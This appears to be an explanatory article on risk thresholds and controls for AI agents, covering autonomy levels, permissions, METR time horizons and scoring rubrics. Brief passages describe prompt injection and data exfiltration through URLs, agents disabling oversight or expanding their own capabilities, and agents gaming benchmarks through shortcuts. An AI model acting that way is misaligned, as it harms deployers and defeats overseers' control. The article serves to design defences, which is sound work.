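# Risk Thresholds for AI Agents and the Controls Tied to Them

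## What an agentic risk threshold is

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code, editing files, sending messages or making payments. An agentic risk threshold is a level of measured risk at which an agent must be given stronger controls or taken out of use. A control is any measure that makes a harmful action less likely or limits its effect, such as a spending cap or a requirement for human approval. Companies that train AI models set thresholds to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, while organisations that deploy agents set them to decide what an agent may do on its own.

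The phrase "agentic risk threshold" has no settled definition, and many schemes that contain such a threshold call it something else. The schemes differ much less in structure than in the terms they use.

### From answers to actions

"Agent" has no standard definition either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, point out that even the leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI's definition emphasizes accomplishing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. Anyone setting a threshold needs a more mechanical definition that shows where a control could go. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, count a system as an agent if it runs a loop in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts with its tools, and observes the outcome.

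Suppose a company asks an agent to refund every customer who paid twice. The model reads the instruction and produces a request to search the payment records. Software around the model, called the harness, turns that request into a real search and hands the result back to the model as new input. The result contains a double charge, so the model requests a refund and the harness sends the money. Then the loop starts again with the next customer. A chatbot that answers one question has no such loop. ("Plan" is shorthand here. Reid and colleagues mean only that the model produces outputs we would associate with planning if a person had produced them.)

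The harness is also the natural place for an approval gate, a point where an action cannot run until a human approves it. The number and placement of these gates partly determine an agent's autonomy, meaning how far its designers let it act without human involvement. Autonomy is a design choice, so the same model can drive one agent that needs approval for every refund and another that issues refunds without approval.

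An agent's wrong action can cause harm directly, while a wrong answer usually causes harm through a reader, who can doubt or discard it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to a company's file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, and the evidence in the logs is lost.

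Deleted logs may be unrecoverable. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, gives permanent deletion, sent communications and payments as its examples of irreversible actions. An agent may finish such an action before anyone reads about it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can outpace human monitoring, and *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) makes the stronger claim that an agent acting at machine speed rules out meaningful oversight of each decision. That is true only if the agent has no gates, where actions wait for a human. Gates reduce the speed that made the agent attractive, and IMDA concedes that continuous oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. Somebody therefore has to choose which actions wait for a human and which go ahead, and a threshold is a way of making that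 choice in advance.

### What every scheme needs

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. For a single action, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) contains a formula:

Risk(a) = Pr(H | e, x, a) × Impact(H) × Exposure(a)

Here *a* is the action an agent is about to take, *H* is a harmful event, and *e* and *x* are the evidence and the context at that moment. The first term is the probability of the harm given the action, evidence and context, the second is its severity, and the third is the range of assets or people that the action affects. The formula is schematic, and a complete version would add up the expected harm over every relevant way the action could go wrong. Because risk also depends on severity and the range affected, a failure rate alone is a poor measure of it. An agent that wires money and fails once a year can carry far more risk than one that books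 meeting rooms and fails every week.

To get from risk to a threshold, a scheme needs four parts:

1. a unit, the thing that someone assesses;
2. a quantity that someone measures for each unit;
3. a level of that quantity;
4. a consequence that follows when a unit reaches the level.

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a scheme for financial institutions that has all four parts. The unit is a system, such as a trading agent. The quantity is a score from 1 to 3, a weighted average of ratings for autonomy, reversibility, blast radius (how far the damage could spread) and policy mutability rate (how fast the system's own decision rules change). The level is 2.5, and the consequence is a mandatory set of controls.

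A trading agent that keeps learning while it trades gets ratings of 3 for autonomy, 2 to 3 for reversibility, 2 for blast radius and 3 for mutability. With equal weights, its score is between 2.5 and 2.75, so the controls become mandatory. But each institution chooses its own weights. One that put more than half the weight on blast radius would score the same agent below 2.5, and the controls would no longer be mandatory. The paper presents the 2.5 threshold as provisional, which seems right.

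A statement can look like a threshold but lack one of its parts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice has a unit (the task) and a consequence (do not use an agent), but no quantity or level, so two managers could disagree about which tasks qualify. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) includes a classification of how much agency a system has alongside its risk score. This classification informs the user but isn't used to calculate the risk tier, so it triggers nothing by itself. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that the level be specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has reached it.

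The unit a threshold applies to deserves more care than it usually gets. It can be one action, as in the formula above, one agent, a system of agents that affect each other, or a model that thousands of customers will build on. A limit that is strict for one unit can be lax for another. For example, if each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, a single action looks safe enough, but a deployment that takes a million actions a day would cause about one serious harm daily on average.

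*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues for fixing the acceptable level of risk in advance, rather than estimating the risk of each case and then deciding. Companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable once they know what it is, and a level fixed in advance removes that discretion. It also ties the estimate to a decision, so the estimate can't be ignored. The paper acknowledges that when a number decides the outcome, the people who produce it have a reason to produce a low one.

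A scheme can also have several thresholds. Two thresholds divide the scale into three bands, called tiers. An agent in the lowest tier may run without further measures, one in the middle tier may run if specified controls are in place, and one in the highest tier may not run.

### Capability, estimated risk and authority

Schemes differ most in the quantity they use, and three quantities matter for agents.

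A capability threshold is based on what a model or agent can do, whether or not anyone permits it. For example, if a model can significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons, its developer might halt work on it until stronger safeguards are in place.

A threshold on estimated risk applies to the harm itself. For example, an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the probability that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

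A threshold on authority limits what an agent has permission to do. For example, an agent may be allowed to make payments up to a fixed amount on its own, while a human must approve anything larger.

Estimated risk is the quantity people actually care about, and Koessler and colleagues regard it as the ideal basis for a threshold. They also regard present estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable. Capability is easier to test but stands at one remove from harm, since the damage a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society has prepared. Their recommendation is a compromise. A company should first state how much risk it would accept, then model the paths from capability to harm, find the capability at which risk would pass the limit, and use that capability as the working trigger. (They treat the computing power that went into training as cruder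 still, fit only for picking out models that deserve a closer look.)

The same reasoning applies to an agent's authority. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a month and sends one in a thousand to the wrong account, it makes ten wrong payments. With a limit of $50 per payment, the expected loss is at most $500 a month; with a limit of $5,000, it could reach $50,000. The limit caps the size of each loss but doesn't change how often the agent makes errors. A deployer who knows what monthly loss is tolerable can therefore calculate the limit, given a decent estimate of the error rate and a cap on the number of payments.

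Authority is also easier for an operator to establish than capability or risk, because it is a setting the operator can look up, while the other two need tests and estimates. But the recorded permissions may understate what an agent can cause. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and then changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. Anyone assessing the tool by itself would have put it in the lowest tier.

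Documents use these terms inconsistently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), the framework of Singapore's government technology agency GovTech, uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can autonomously execute with the tools and resources it has access to, such as running code or making business transactions. In the terms above, that is largely authority. IMDA likewise uses "authority" and "capabilities" as synonyms for the range of actions an agent has permission to take. Koessler and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework used "risk thresholds" for what were actually capability thresholds. Readers therefore have to check what a threshold measures to know what kind it is.

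### The developer's decision and the deployer's

A developer trains a model, and a deployer puts an agent built on it to work. One company can do both, and IMDA places other firms between the two: those that sell agent platforms or finished agents, and those that supply tools. The developer decides whether to begin a large training run, whether to release the resulting model, and with what safeguards. The deployer's decisions are about a whole system, meaning a particular model with particular tools, permissions and data, doing a particular job.

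Neither the developer nor the deployer can make the other's decision. A developer can test whether a model is able to write working attack code but cannot foresee that some customer will connect it to the payroll. The deployer knows about the payroll but has usually had no part in training the model. A model can therefore stay below every threshold its developer has set and still drive an agent that nobody should run, because an agent with write access can wipe a production database without exceptional ability. The controls a deployer needs also depend on the use. Reid and colleagues observe that the same type of failure can justify very different controls in two deployments, so they decline to prescribe any.

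IMDA holds that the deploying organisation remains accountable for what its agents do, even when it buys them from a supplier. It advises the organisation to look for gaps in its supplier contracts and, if it finds any, to reconsider whether the deployment is within its risk tolerance. The deployer also needs to repeat its decision whenever the agent gains a new tool or permission, since each addition makes it a different system. The organisation in the procurement scenario had evaluated the agent's permissions only once, at initial deployment.

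### Other names and older relatives

The idea of an agentic risk threshold goes by several names. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* uses the term "risk tier". *Recursive Governance* (2026) uses a materiality score, based on the harm an agent could do, its degree of autonomy and the tools it has. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal ceilings on an "agency level", beyond which development or deployment would have to stop. Other schemes use autonomy levels, and general risk management standards use the terms "risk limits" or "risk tolerances".

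The autonomy levels come from research on automation. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, MIT engineers studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, described ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the highest level, the computer decides alone whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. The engineering body SAE International first published a similar scale for driving automation in 2014, with levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the driver must supervise throughout. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, and the driver must take over on request.

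These scales describe who does what. They don't measure harm or attach consequences to a level, so a fully automatic lawnmower and a fully automatic reactor would be at the same level. Safety regulation does attach consequences to levels of risk. In American aviation, Koessler and colleagues report, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, many industries require operators to bring risk as low as reasonably practicable, which usually means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

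In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals and found that all four test for a defined condition, rate the resulting risk, and take a defined action if the risk is too high. Food producers in several countries also draw up plans that name the critical points in production where they must prevent or reduce a hazard. An approval gate serves much the same purpose for an agent. Such rules often came late. The United States, for example, adopted safety guidelines for federally owned dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the collapse of the Teton Dam in 1976.

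The numerical limits above have an agreed denominator, the flight-hour or the plant-year, but nobody has settled whether to count an agent's failures per action, per task or per month. In the older industries, a public authority also defines the acceptable risk, and the operator has to prove that it stays within it. When Behrens and Özcan reviewed the frontier AI companies in October 2024, the companies were defining acceptable risk for themselves. A deployer faces the same problem on a smaller scale if the department that wants an agent also rates its risk. *Recursive Governance* partly addresses this by requiring the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign the business line owner's score for potential harm.

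## Choosing what to measure

A company might run two agents. The payment agent uses a small, cheap model. It matches suppliers' invoices to purchase orders and wires payments of up to $20,000 each. The document agent uses one of the strongest models available. It can open every contract, personnel file and piece of source code the company has, and it writes reports on them for staff, but it cannot change, send or buy anything. Both agents work overnight without asking for approval.

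If the company fears losing money to wrong payments, the payment agent needs the stricter controls, since the document agent cannot pay anyone. The document agent needs them if the company fears that an employee will see files meant for someone else, or that a disgruntled engineer will get expert help finding holes in the company's software. Ranking the two agents by a given quantity can be correct for one of these harms and wrong for another, so whoever sets a threshold has to choose the harm before the quantity.

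### Autonomy

Autonomy is an obvious first thing to measure, because an agent that never waits for a human gives nobody the chance to stop a mistake. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels, each named after the role it leaves to the user. The paper illustrates all five with the same request, from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT came out.

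1. Operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries or summarises a report on request.
2. Collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work. The user can take over any of the agent's tasks at any moment.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and does the work, asking the user for preferences and expertise along the way. The user can comment, pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
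4. Approver. The agent contacts the user only when it cannot go on alone, for instance because it needs a password or has reached an action that requires a signature.
5. Observer. The agent does everything. The user can read the logs and press an off-switch.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision separable from capability, because an agent's autonomy can change while its model, tools and computer stay the same. Even a weak agent, such as one whose only tool is a calculator, has high autonomy in their account if someone leaves it running unattended.

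The calculator agent and both of the company's agents would be at level 5. Like the older automation scales, these levels don't measure harm. An agent's level affects the chance that somebody catches an error in time, but not how large the error can be.

Agents at different autonomy levels can pose about the same risk. Feng and colleagues consider a safety framework that tests whether an agent can earn money by itself. A level 5 agent passes, while a level 4 agent fails because it stops for approval. If the approval is a single click, the two agents are about equally risky. Feng and colleagues also worry that disengaged users will approve whatever the agent proposes, which would make level 4 little different from level 5 in practice.

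One proposed way to establish an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on test tasks with no human help. An agent that passes is at level 5. If it fails, a standby user grants approvals, then gives advice, and so on down the levels until the agent passes. The amount of help it needed determines its level.

This procedure makes the result depend on capability again. Suppose the payment agent gets too many invoices wrong to pass when working alone. The test would place it at level 4 or below because it needs help to do the job well, but in deployment it gets no help and still wires money alone. A threshold should be based on the deployed configuration, specifically which actions wait for a person and whether that person can refuse. An operator can read much of this from the harness. Feng and colleagues object, fairly, that code does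 not show how users and agents actually interact, but an operator can learn that from logs of real use.

### Autonomy in use

In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, published in February 2026, Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents had made through its public API. It used its own model, Claude, to classify them. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. About 0.8%, or 8,000 per million, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

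The study also covered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the work that follows one human message), compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The same product therefore ran at several of Feng's levels, depending on who was using it, so a deployer has to rate how a particular team runs an agent rather than the product.

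The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Running time is an unreliable measure of risk, even though any harness can log it. The payment agent could wire a lot of money in 45 seconds, and slower hardware would lengthen turns without raising the risk.

### Authority and reach

An agent's authority, meaning what it is permitted to do, covers much of what autonomy leaves out. Khoo and colleagues at GovTech Singapore classify agents by 13 types of permitted action, which they call capabilities. Three are "cognitive", such as planning and delegating to other agents. Seven are forms of interaction, including web search, official communication and business transactions. The last three are operational: running code, managing files and data, and managing systems.

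They prefer types of action to a list of tools because many tools do the same thing, as four rival search services do, while a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub allows several quite different actions. Rules for each tool would soon be out of date. Types of action are also easier for people without technical training to understand, and those people often know best how serious a failure would be.

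Two hypothetical agents show how the classification works. Researcher compiles reports from the web and has three of the 13 types. Vibe Coder builds and deploys simple web apps for people who cannot program, and has seven. From a draft list of risks, 38 apply to Researcher and 48 to Vibe Coder. The totals are close because many risks apply to any agent with a model, instructions and tools. Permitted actions account for only about ten of Researcher's risks and about twenty of Vibe Coder's. After each company sets aside the risks it considers too minor or too unlikely, Researcher has 10 left and Vibe Coder has 25. Part of that gap exists because Vibe Coder's imagined owner is more cautious.

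Khoo and colleagues hold that systems with more of these capabilities are inherently riskier. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the capability types are coarse. "Business transactions" covers both an agent that may spend $20 and one that may spend $2 million. "File and data management" covers both reading and overwriting, so the document agent shares a type with an agent that could wipe the database. A deployer who starts from this list should also specify the largest single payment, the number of payments a day, the number of records the agent can access, and whether anyone can undo a change.

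That list should include read access. Khoo and colleagues assess the risk of prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions on a malicious website. For Researcher, which only searches and writes, they rate the likelihood 5 out of 5 and the impact 4. They also warn of risks that arise only when two capabilities combine. For example, if the document agent gained web access, a malicious page could induce it to put confidential text into the address of the next page it requested, which would send the text to that page's owner even though both permissions are read-only.

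*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) published in November 2025, combines authority with autonomy. It uses "agency" for the actions a system is permitted to take, and "autonomy" for how freely the system acts within those permissions. The matrix has four scopes, which AWS illustrates with a calendar agent. In scope 1, the agent looks up free times and a human books the meeting. In scope 2, it proposes a time and sends the invitation if the human agrees. In scope 3, a human asks for a meeting and the agent books the best slot without checking back. In scope 4, the agent sees in a meeting summary that six people agreed to a whiteboard session on Friday, and books it without being asked.

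AWS points out that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse. Yet its comparison of the scopes pairs no agency with no autonomy, limited with limited, high with high, and full with full. The matrix is in effect a single four-step scale, with no proper place for an agent that has much of one and little of the other. The document agent is read-only, as in scope 1, but it plans its own work, which scope 1 rules out. The payment agent acts without approval, as in scope 3, but it falls far short of the access to multiple systems that AWS associates with that scope. In another post, AWS describes the matrix simply as a way to match the rigor of controls to a system's level of autonomy. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) proposed a version with more dimensions within a month of the matrix's release.

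### Capability

Limiting an agent's authority helps only if the agent can't get around the limit. AWS's concerns for its highest scope include agents that disable human oversight or expand their own capabilities without authorization. A strong model might get around a read-only setting that would probably stop a weak one, so even a deployer who sets permissions carefully has reason to consider capability.

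The best-known general measure of agent capability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task it has a given chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would take. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed at about half the tasks that take an expert two hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

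To construct the measure, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fitted a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

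where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. Then *b* is about 0.86, and the same curve implies a 99% horizon of about 12 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of under a minute. Nobody should trust an extrapolation that far from the data. Still, it shows why a company that pays suppliers, and needs something like 99.9%, learns little from a figure for 50%.

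The strongest models can now finish tasks that take a person roughly 40 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report by The Information, says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of these tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. METR's first analysis found a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration to four months in 2024.

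The update's full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", which matters for anyone setting a threshold on them. Long tasks are scarce. Even after METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January, only 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A 24-hour threshold would have fallen well inside that interval, so the measurement could not have settled whether the model had crossed it.

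METR's later tasks are longer, but the times humans need for them remain uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 40 hours could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more certain than any single model's horizon, but a threshold applies to a single model's horizon.

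Task difficulty also rises unevenly with task length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer spaces its thresholds at equal multiples of task length, the tiers will cover very unequal ranges of difficulty.

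METR's tasks are also biased towards software. Those in its original collection all involved software engineering or research, a limitation that METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges before trying similar methods on areas such as self-driving and computer use. Software suits this kind of testing because a program can check the answer, and reinforcement learning has improved models fastest on tasks that can be checked this way. The latest update adds tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

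Results from ordinary work support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tests six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's capability index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from that index with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. The comparison depends on converting one index into another, and Naam's list of objections includes doubts about Epoch's index, but the conversion alone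 is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A deployer will learn more from tests on its own tasks, and Lassiter and Bent have catalogued measures it can use. One of them, the Tool Dexterity Index, gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. An agent that used its tools well 95 times out of 100 and misused them five times would score 0.90. The score is the same whether the five misuses were clumsy searches or transfers to the wrong account, so it can help estimate likelihood but not severity. Lassiter and Bent also report that agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their benchmark scores, and that evaluations seldom catch them.

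Capability is also an awkward measure because it can raise or lower risk. A better model would make the payment agent safer, because it would misread fewer invoices, but it would make the document agent more dangerous in the hands of the disgruntled engineer. A rule that tightens controls as capability rises suits misuse and loss of control, but if applied to ordinary mistakes, it would put the lightest controls on the weak payment agent.

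### Profiles with several axes

Since each quantity leaves something out, several researchers rate agents on more than one. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel use four ratings in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025): autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction; efficacy, the ability to perceive and affect an environment; goal complexity, how complicated an agent's objectives can be; and generality, how wide a range of tasks and settings it can handle. The payment agent is high in autonomy, fairly high in efficacy and low in the other two. The document agent is high in everything except its effect on the environment. Together the ratings show how the two agents differ, which no single scale did, but they leave out how sensitive the files within an agent's reach are. Medical records, for example, are treated the same as cafeteria menus.

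Zeynep Engin and David Hand, in *Toward Adaptive Categories* (2025), propose three axes: decision authority, process autonomy and accountability. Unlike all the quantities above, accountability depends on the organisation as well as the agent. If nobody at the company answers for what the payment agent does, there is reason for concern even if the agent never changes. Engin and Hand treat the axes as continuous and expect systems to move along them, with controls taking effect when a system crosses a critical point. This approach suits agents because their permissions tend to grow. Khoo and colleagues find the idea appealing but doubt that organisations can quantify the axes accurately or calibrate the critical points.

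Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions to establish how far a system counts as an agent: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior and temporal coherence (staying consistent across memory, context and intent). Ratings on these dimensions are a poor guide to how much harm a system could do. A program that plays online chess all day, learns from its losses and never loses track of its plans could rate highly on most of the five while posing little risk of harm.

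### One axis or several

The table shows which of the company's two agents scores higher on each of four quantities, and whether that agent is riskier for each harm.

| Quantity | Higher value | Wrong payments | Leaked files | Expert help for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | Neither | No ranking | No ranking | No ranking |
| Power to pay or change things | Payment agent | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
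| Data within reach | Document agent | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Capability | Document agent | Wrong | Correct | Correct |

Some of the entries are correct only by luck. Suppose the company swaps the two models, so that the payment agent now has the strong one. The payment agent is still the one that can lose money, and the document agent is still the one that can leak files, but the ranking by capability has reversed and is now wrong about leaks. Capability still ranks the agents correctly for help to an attacker, because expertise moves with the model, but data within reach no longer does. Anyone choosing a measure can test it the same way, by changing one feature of an agent and checking whether the measure and the harm change together.

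A manager can apply a single-axis threshold without training, an auditor can check it, and two people are likely to reach the same answer. If the company deploys only payment agents, a dollar limit is probably the best threshold, and a four-part profile would add work without changing any decision.

Rating agents on several axes becomes more useful as agents become more varied. Different axes also call for different remedies. AWS observes that agency requires boundaries and permission systems, while autonomy requires oversight mechanisms. With only a single rating of "high risk", the operator still has to work out whether to cut a spending limit or add an approver. But four axes with five levels each allow 625 combinations, and no company will write a rule for every one.

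A deployer with a mix of agents can avoid most of this by choosing measures separately for each harm. It can start with authority and reach, measured in natural units such as dollars per day or the number of personnel files. The agent's degree of autonomy then determines how likely someone is to stop a mistake. Capability matters where the harm depends on skill, and for checking whether the agent's limits will hold. A developer has to rely mostly on capability because it cannot foresee what permissions its customers will grant.

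If each quantity has its own limit, and crossing that limit triggers its own controls, the deployer only has to know whether an agent has crossed it. Adding the quantities into one score also requires that a given change in one always offset the same amount of another. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do. If that is right, nobody can say how many hours of time horizon should offset one approval gate, and the weights in such a score reflect the judgment of whoever chose them.

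## Turning measurements into a score and a threshold

Many organisations combine their measurements into one score because a single number is easy to compare with a threshold. How they combine the measurements can determine whether the score crosses that threshold.

Suppose an online retailer runs a refund agent. It reads customers' requests, checks them against order and payment records, and pays refunds of up to $500 without review. Staff handle anything larger. One published rule puts this agent in the middle tier and another puts it in the highest. A third rates each thing that could go wrong with the agent instead of assigning the agent a tier.

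### A weighted score

*Recursive Governance*, which is written for financial institutions, calculates an agent's materiality score as

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

*I* is impact, the greatest harm a wrong or manipulated output could do, from 1 to 10. *A* is autonomy, from 1 (a human approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). *T* is a tool score. Each tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, each that reads an external source adds 1, each that makes reversible changes adds 2.5, and each that makes irreversible changes, such as wire transfers, adds 5. *T* can't exceed 20, so *R* can't exceed 38. The thresholds are 15.2 and 28.5, which are 40% and 75% of that maximum.

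The refund agent has autonomy 4, the level at which only exceptions go to a human. Scoring its impact takes more judgment because the scale describes only three of its ten levels: 1 for looking up information, 5 for advising a human who makes consequential decisions, and 10 for direct write access to a trading or credit system with no human confirmation. The refund agent moves money itself, but in small amounts, so 7 is reasonable. It has one tool that pays refunds (5), two that update orders and draft replies (2.5 each), and two that look up records (0.5 each), for a tool score of 11. R is therefore 0.6 × (4 × 7) + 0.4 × 11 = 21.2, in the middle tier.

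Another assessor could rate the impact differently and still get the same tier, because the agent stays in the middle tier at any impact from 5 to 10. At 10 it scores 28.4, just below the upper threshold. The drawback is that if the retailer raised the refund limit from $500 to $50,000, the higher impact rating alone could not move the agent into the highest tier.

The cap on the tool score is meant to keep a long list of harmless tools from dominating the total. The paper's example is an agent that indexes documents, with impact 2, autonomy 1 and 60 read-only tools. If the formula simply added the tool weights to impact times autonomy, the indexer would score 32 and rank near agents that execute trades. Under the actual formula it scores 9.2, in the lowest tier. Most of this reduction comes from the 0.4 weight on the tool score, since without the cap the indexer would still score only 13.2.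 The cap affects the indexer's tier only when the list is longer. Without it, 70 read-only tools would put the indexer in the middle tier, and 137 would put it in the highest.

The cap also hides important differences between agents. An agent with four irreversible tools, which let it wire money, trade, approve loans and delete accounts, gets the same maximum tool score of 20 as one with 40 read-only dashboards. *Recursive Governance* describes this maximum as a choice made for its simulation, which a real institution would calibrate against its own data.

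The breadth of an agent's tools can raise its tier, contrary to the paper's abstract. Tools add at most 8 points, too few to lift an agent out of the lowest tier if it scores almost nothing on impact and autonomy. But an agent with impact 5 and autonomy 3 scores 9 without tools and 17 with 40 read-only ones, which moves it from the lowest tier to the middle. In the paper's inventory of 17 simulated agents, the "capital reporter" gets 24.0 points from impact and autonomy, and its tools raise its total to 29.0, in the highest tier.

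A more serious weakness is that human approval lowers an agent's score even if the approver doesn't review the actions. If a human approves each action of an agent with impact 10 and every irreversible tool a bank could give it, the agent scores at most 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, which puts it in the lowest tier. Agents in that tier need only a check on the distribution of their outputs before launch, while those in the highest tier must also pass tests for prompt injection. The bank could therefore skip those tests for an agent with access to its trading system because a person approves its actions. If that person approves everything without reading it, autonomy is 5 in practice, and the score should be 38, the highest possible.

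Requiring approval for every trade is a strong control when it works. But *Recursive Governance* presents R as a measure of inherent risk, the risk before controls, and approval is a control. It may also count twice, because the description of impact 10 mentions the absence of human confirmation. A bank can therefore calculate the score both with and without approval. The gap between 14 and 38 shows how much depends on the approver, and an agent with a gap that large should not get the lightest checks.

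### Taking the maximum

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including the actions it may take, the sensitivity of its data, its blast radius and how reversible its actions are. An agent is in the highest tier if it scores a 3 on any dimension or is fully autonomous, meaning level 5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues, where the user only observes. Any other agent with at least one 2 is in the middle tier, and one that scores 1 on every dimension is in the lowest.

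The rubric gives a 3 to agents with "full transaction execution authority". The refund agent executes payments, so it goes in the highest tier even if its other eleven ratings are all 1. In the weighted score, the refund tool contributed only 2 points out of 38. The two rules give different results because only the weighted score lets modest ratings elsewhere make up for a dangerous permission.

TrustX defends using the maximum with the example of a decision support system, such as one that advises doctors. The system makes few decisions and takes no actions, so its average rating is only 1.42, which hides its score of 3 for working with regulated data. Anyone designing a rubric could also lower most agents' averages, but not their maximums, by adding a dimension on which those agents score 1.

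But the maximum puts great weight on individual ratings, and TrustX acknowledges that users may rate the same agent differently. They could disagree, for example, about whether authority to pay up to $500 is "full" authority. TrustX applies its rubric to a typical transaction agent, one that executes purchases and payments for a company, and gives it a 1 for permitted actions, the rating for agents that only read or advise. That agent lands in the middle tier. If the retailer rated its refund agent the same way, that agent could also land in the middle tier, and the disagreement with the weighted score would disappear. Changing the agent's impact by one level moves the weighted score by only 2.4 points.

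A score of 3 also doesn't mean the same amount of harm on every dimension. For example, nobody can recall a sent email, so on a strict reading an agent that emails the lunch menu to one office scores 3 for reversibility, which puts it in the highest tier with surgical robots.

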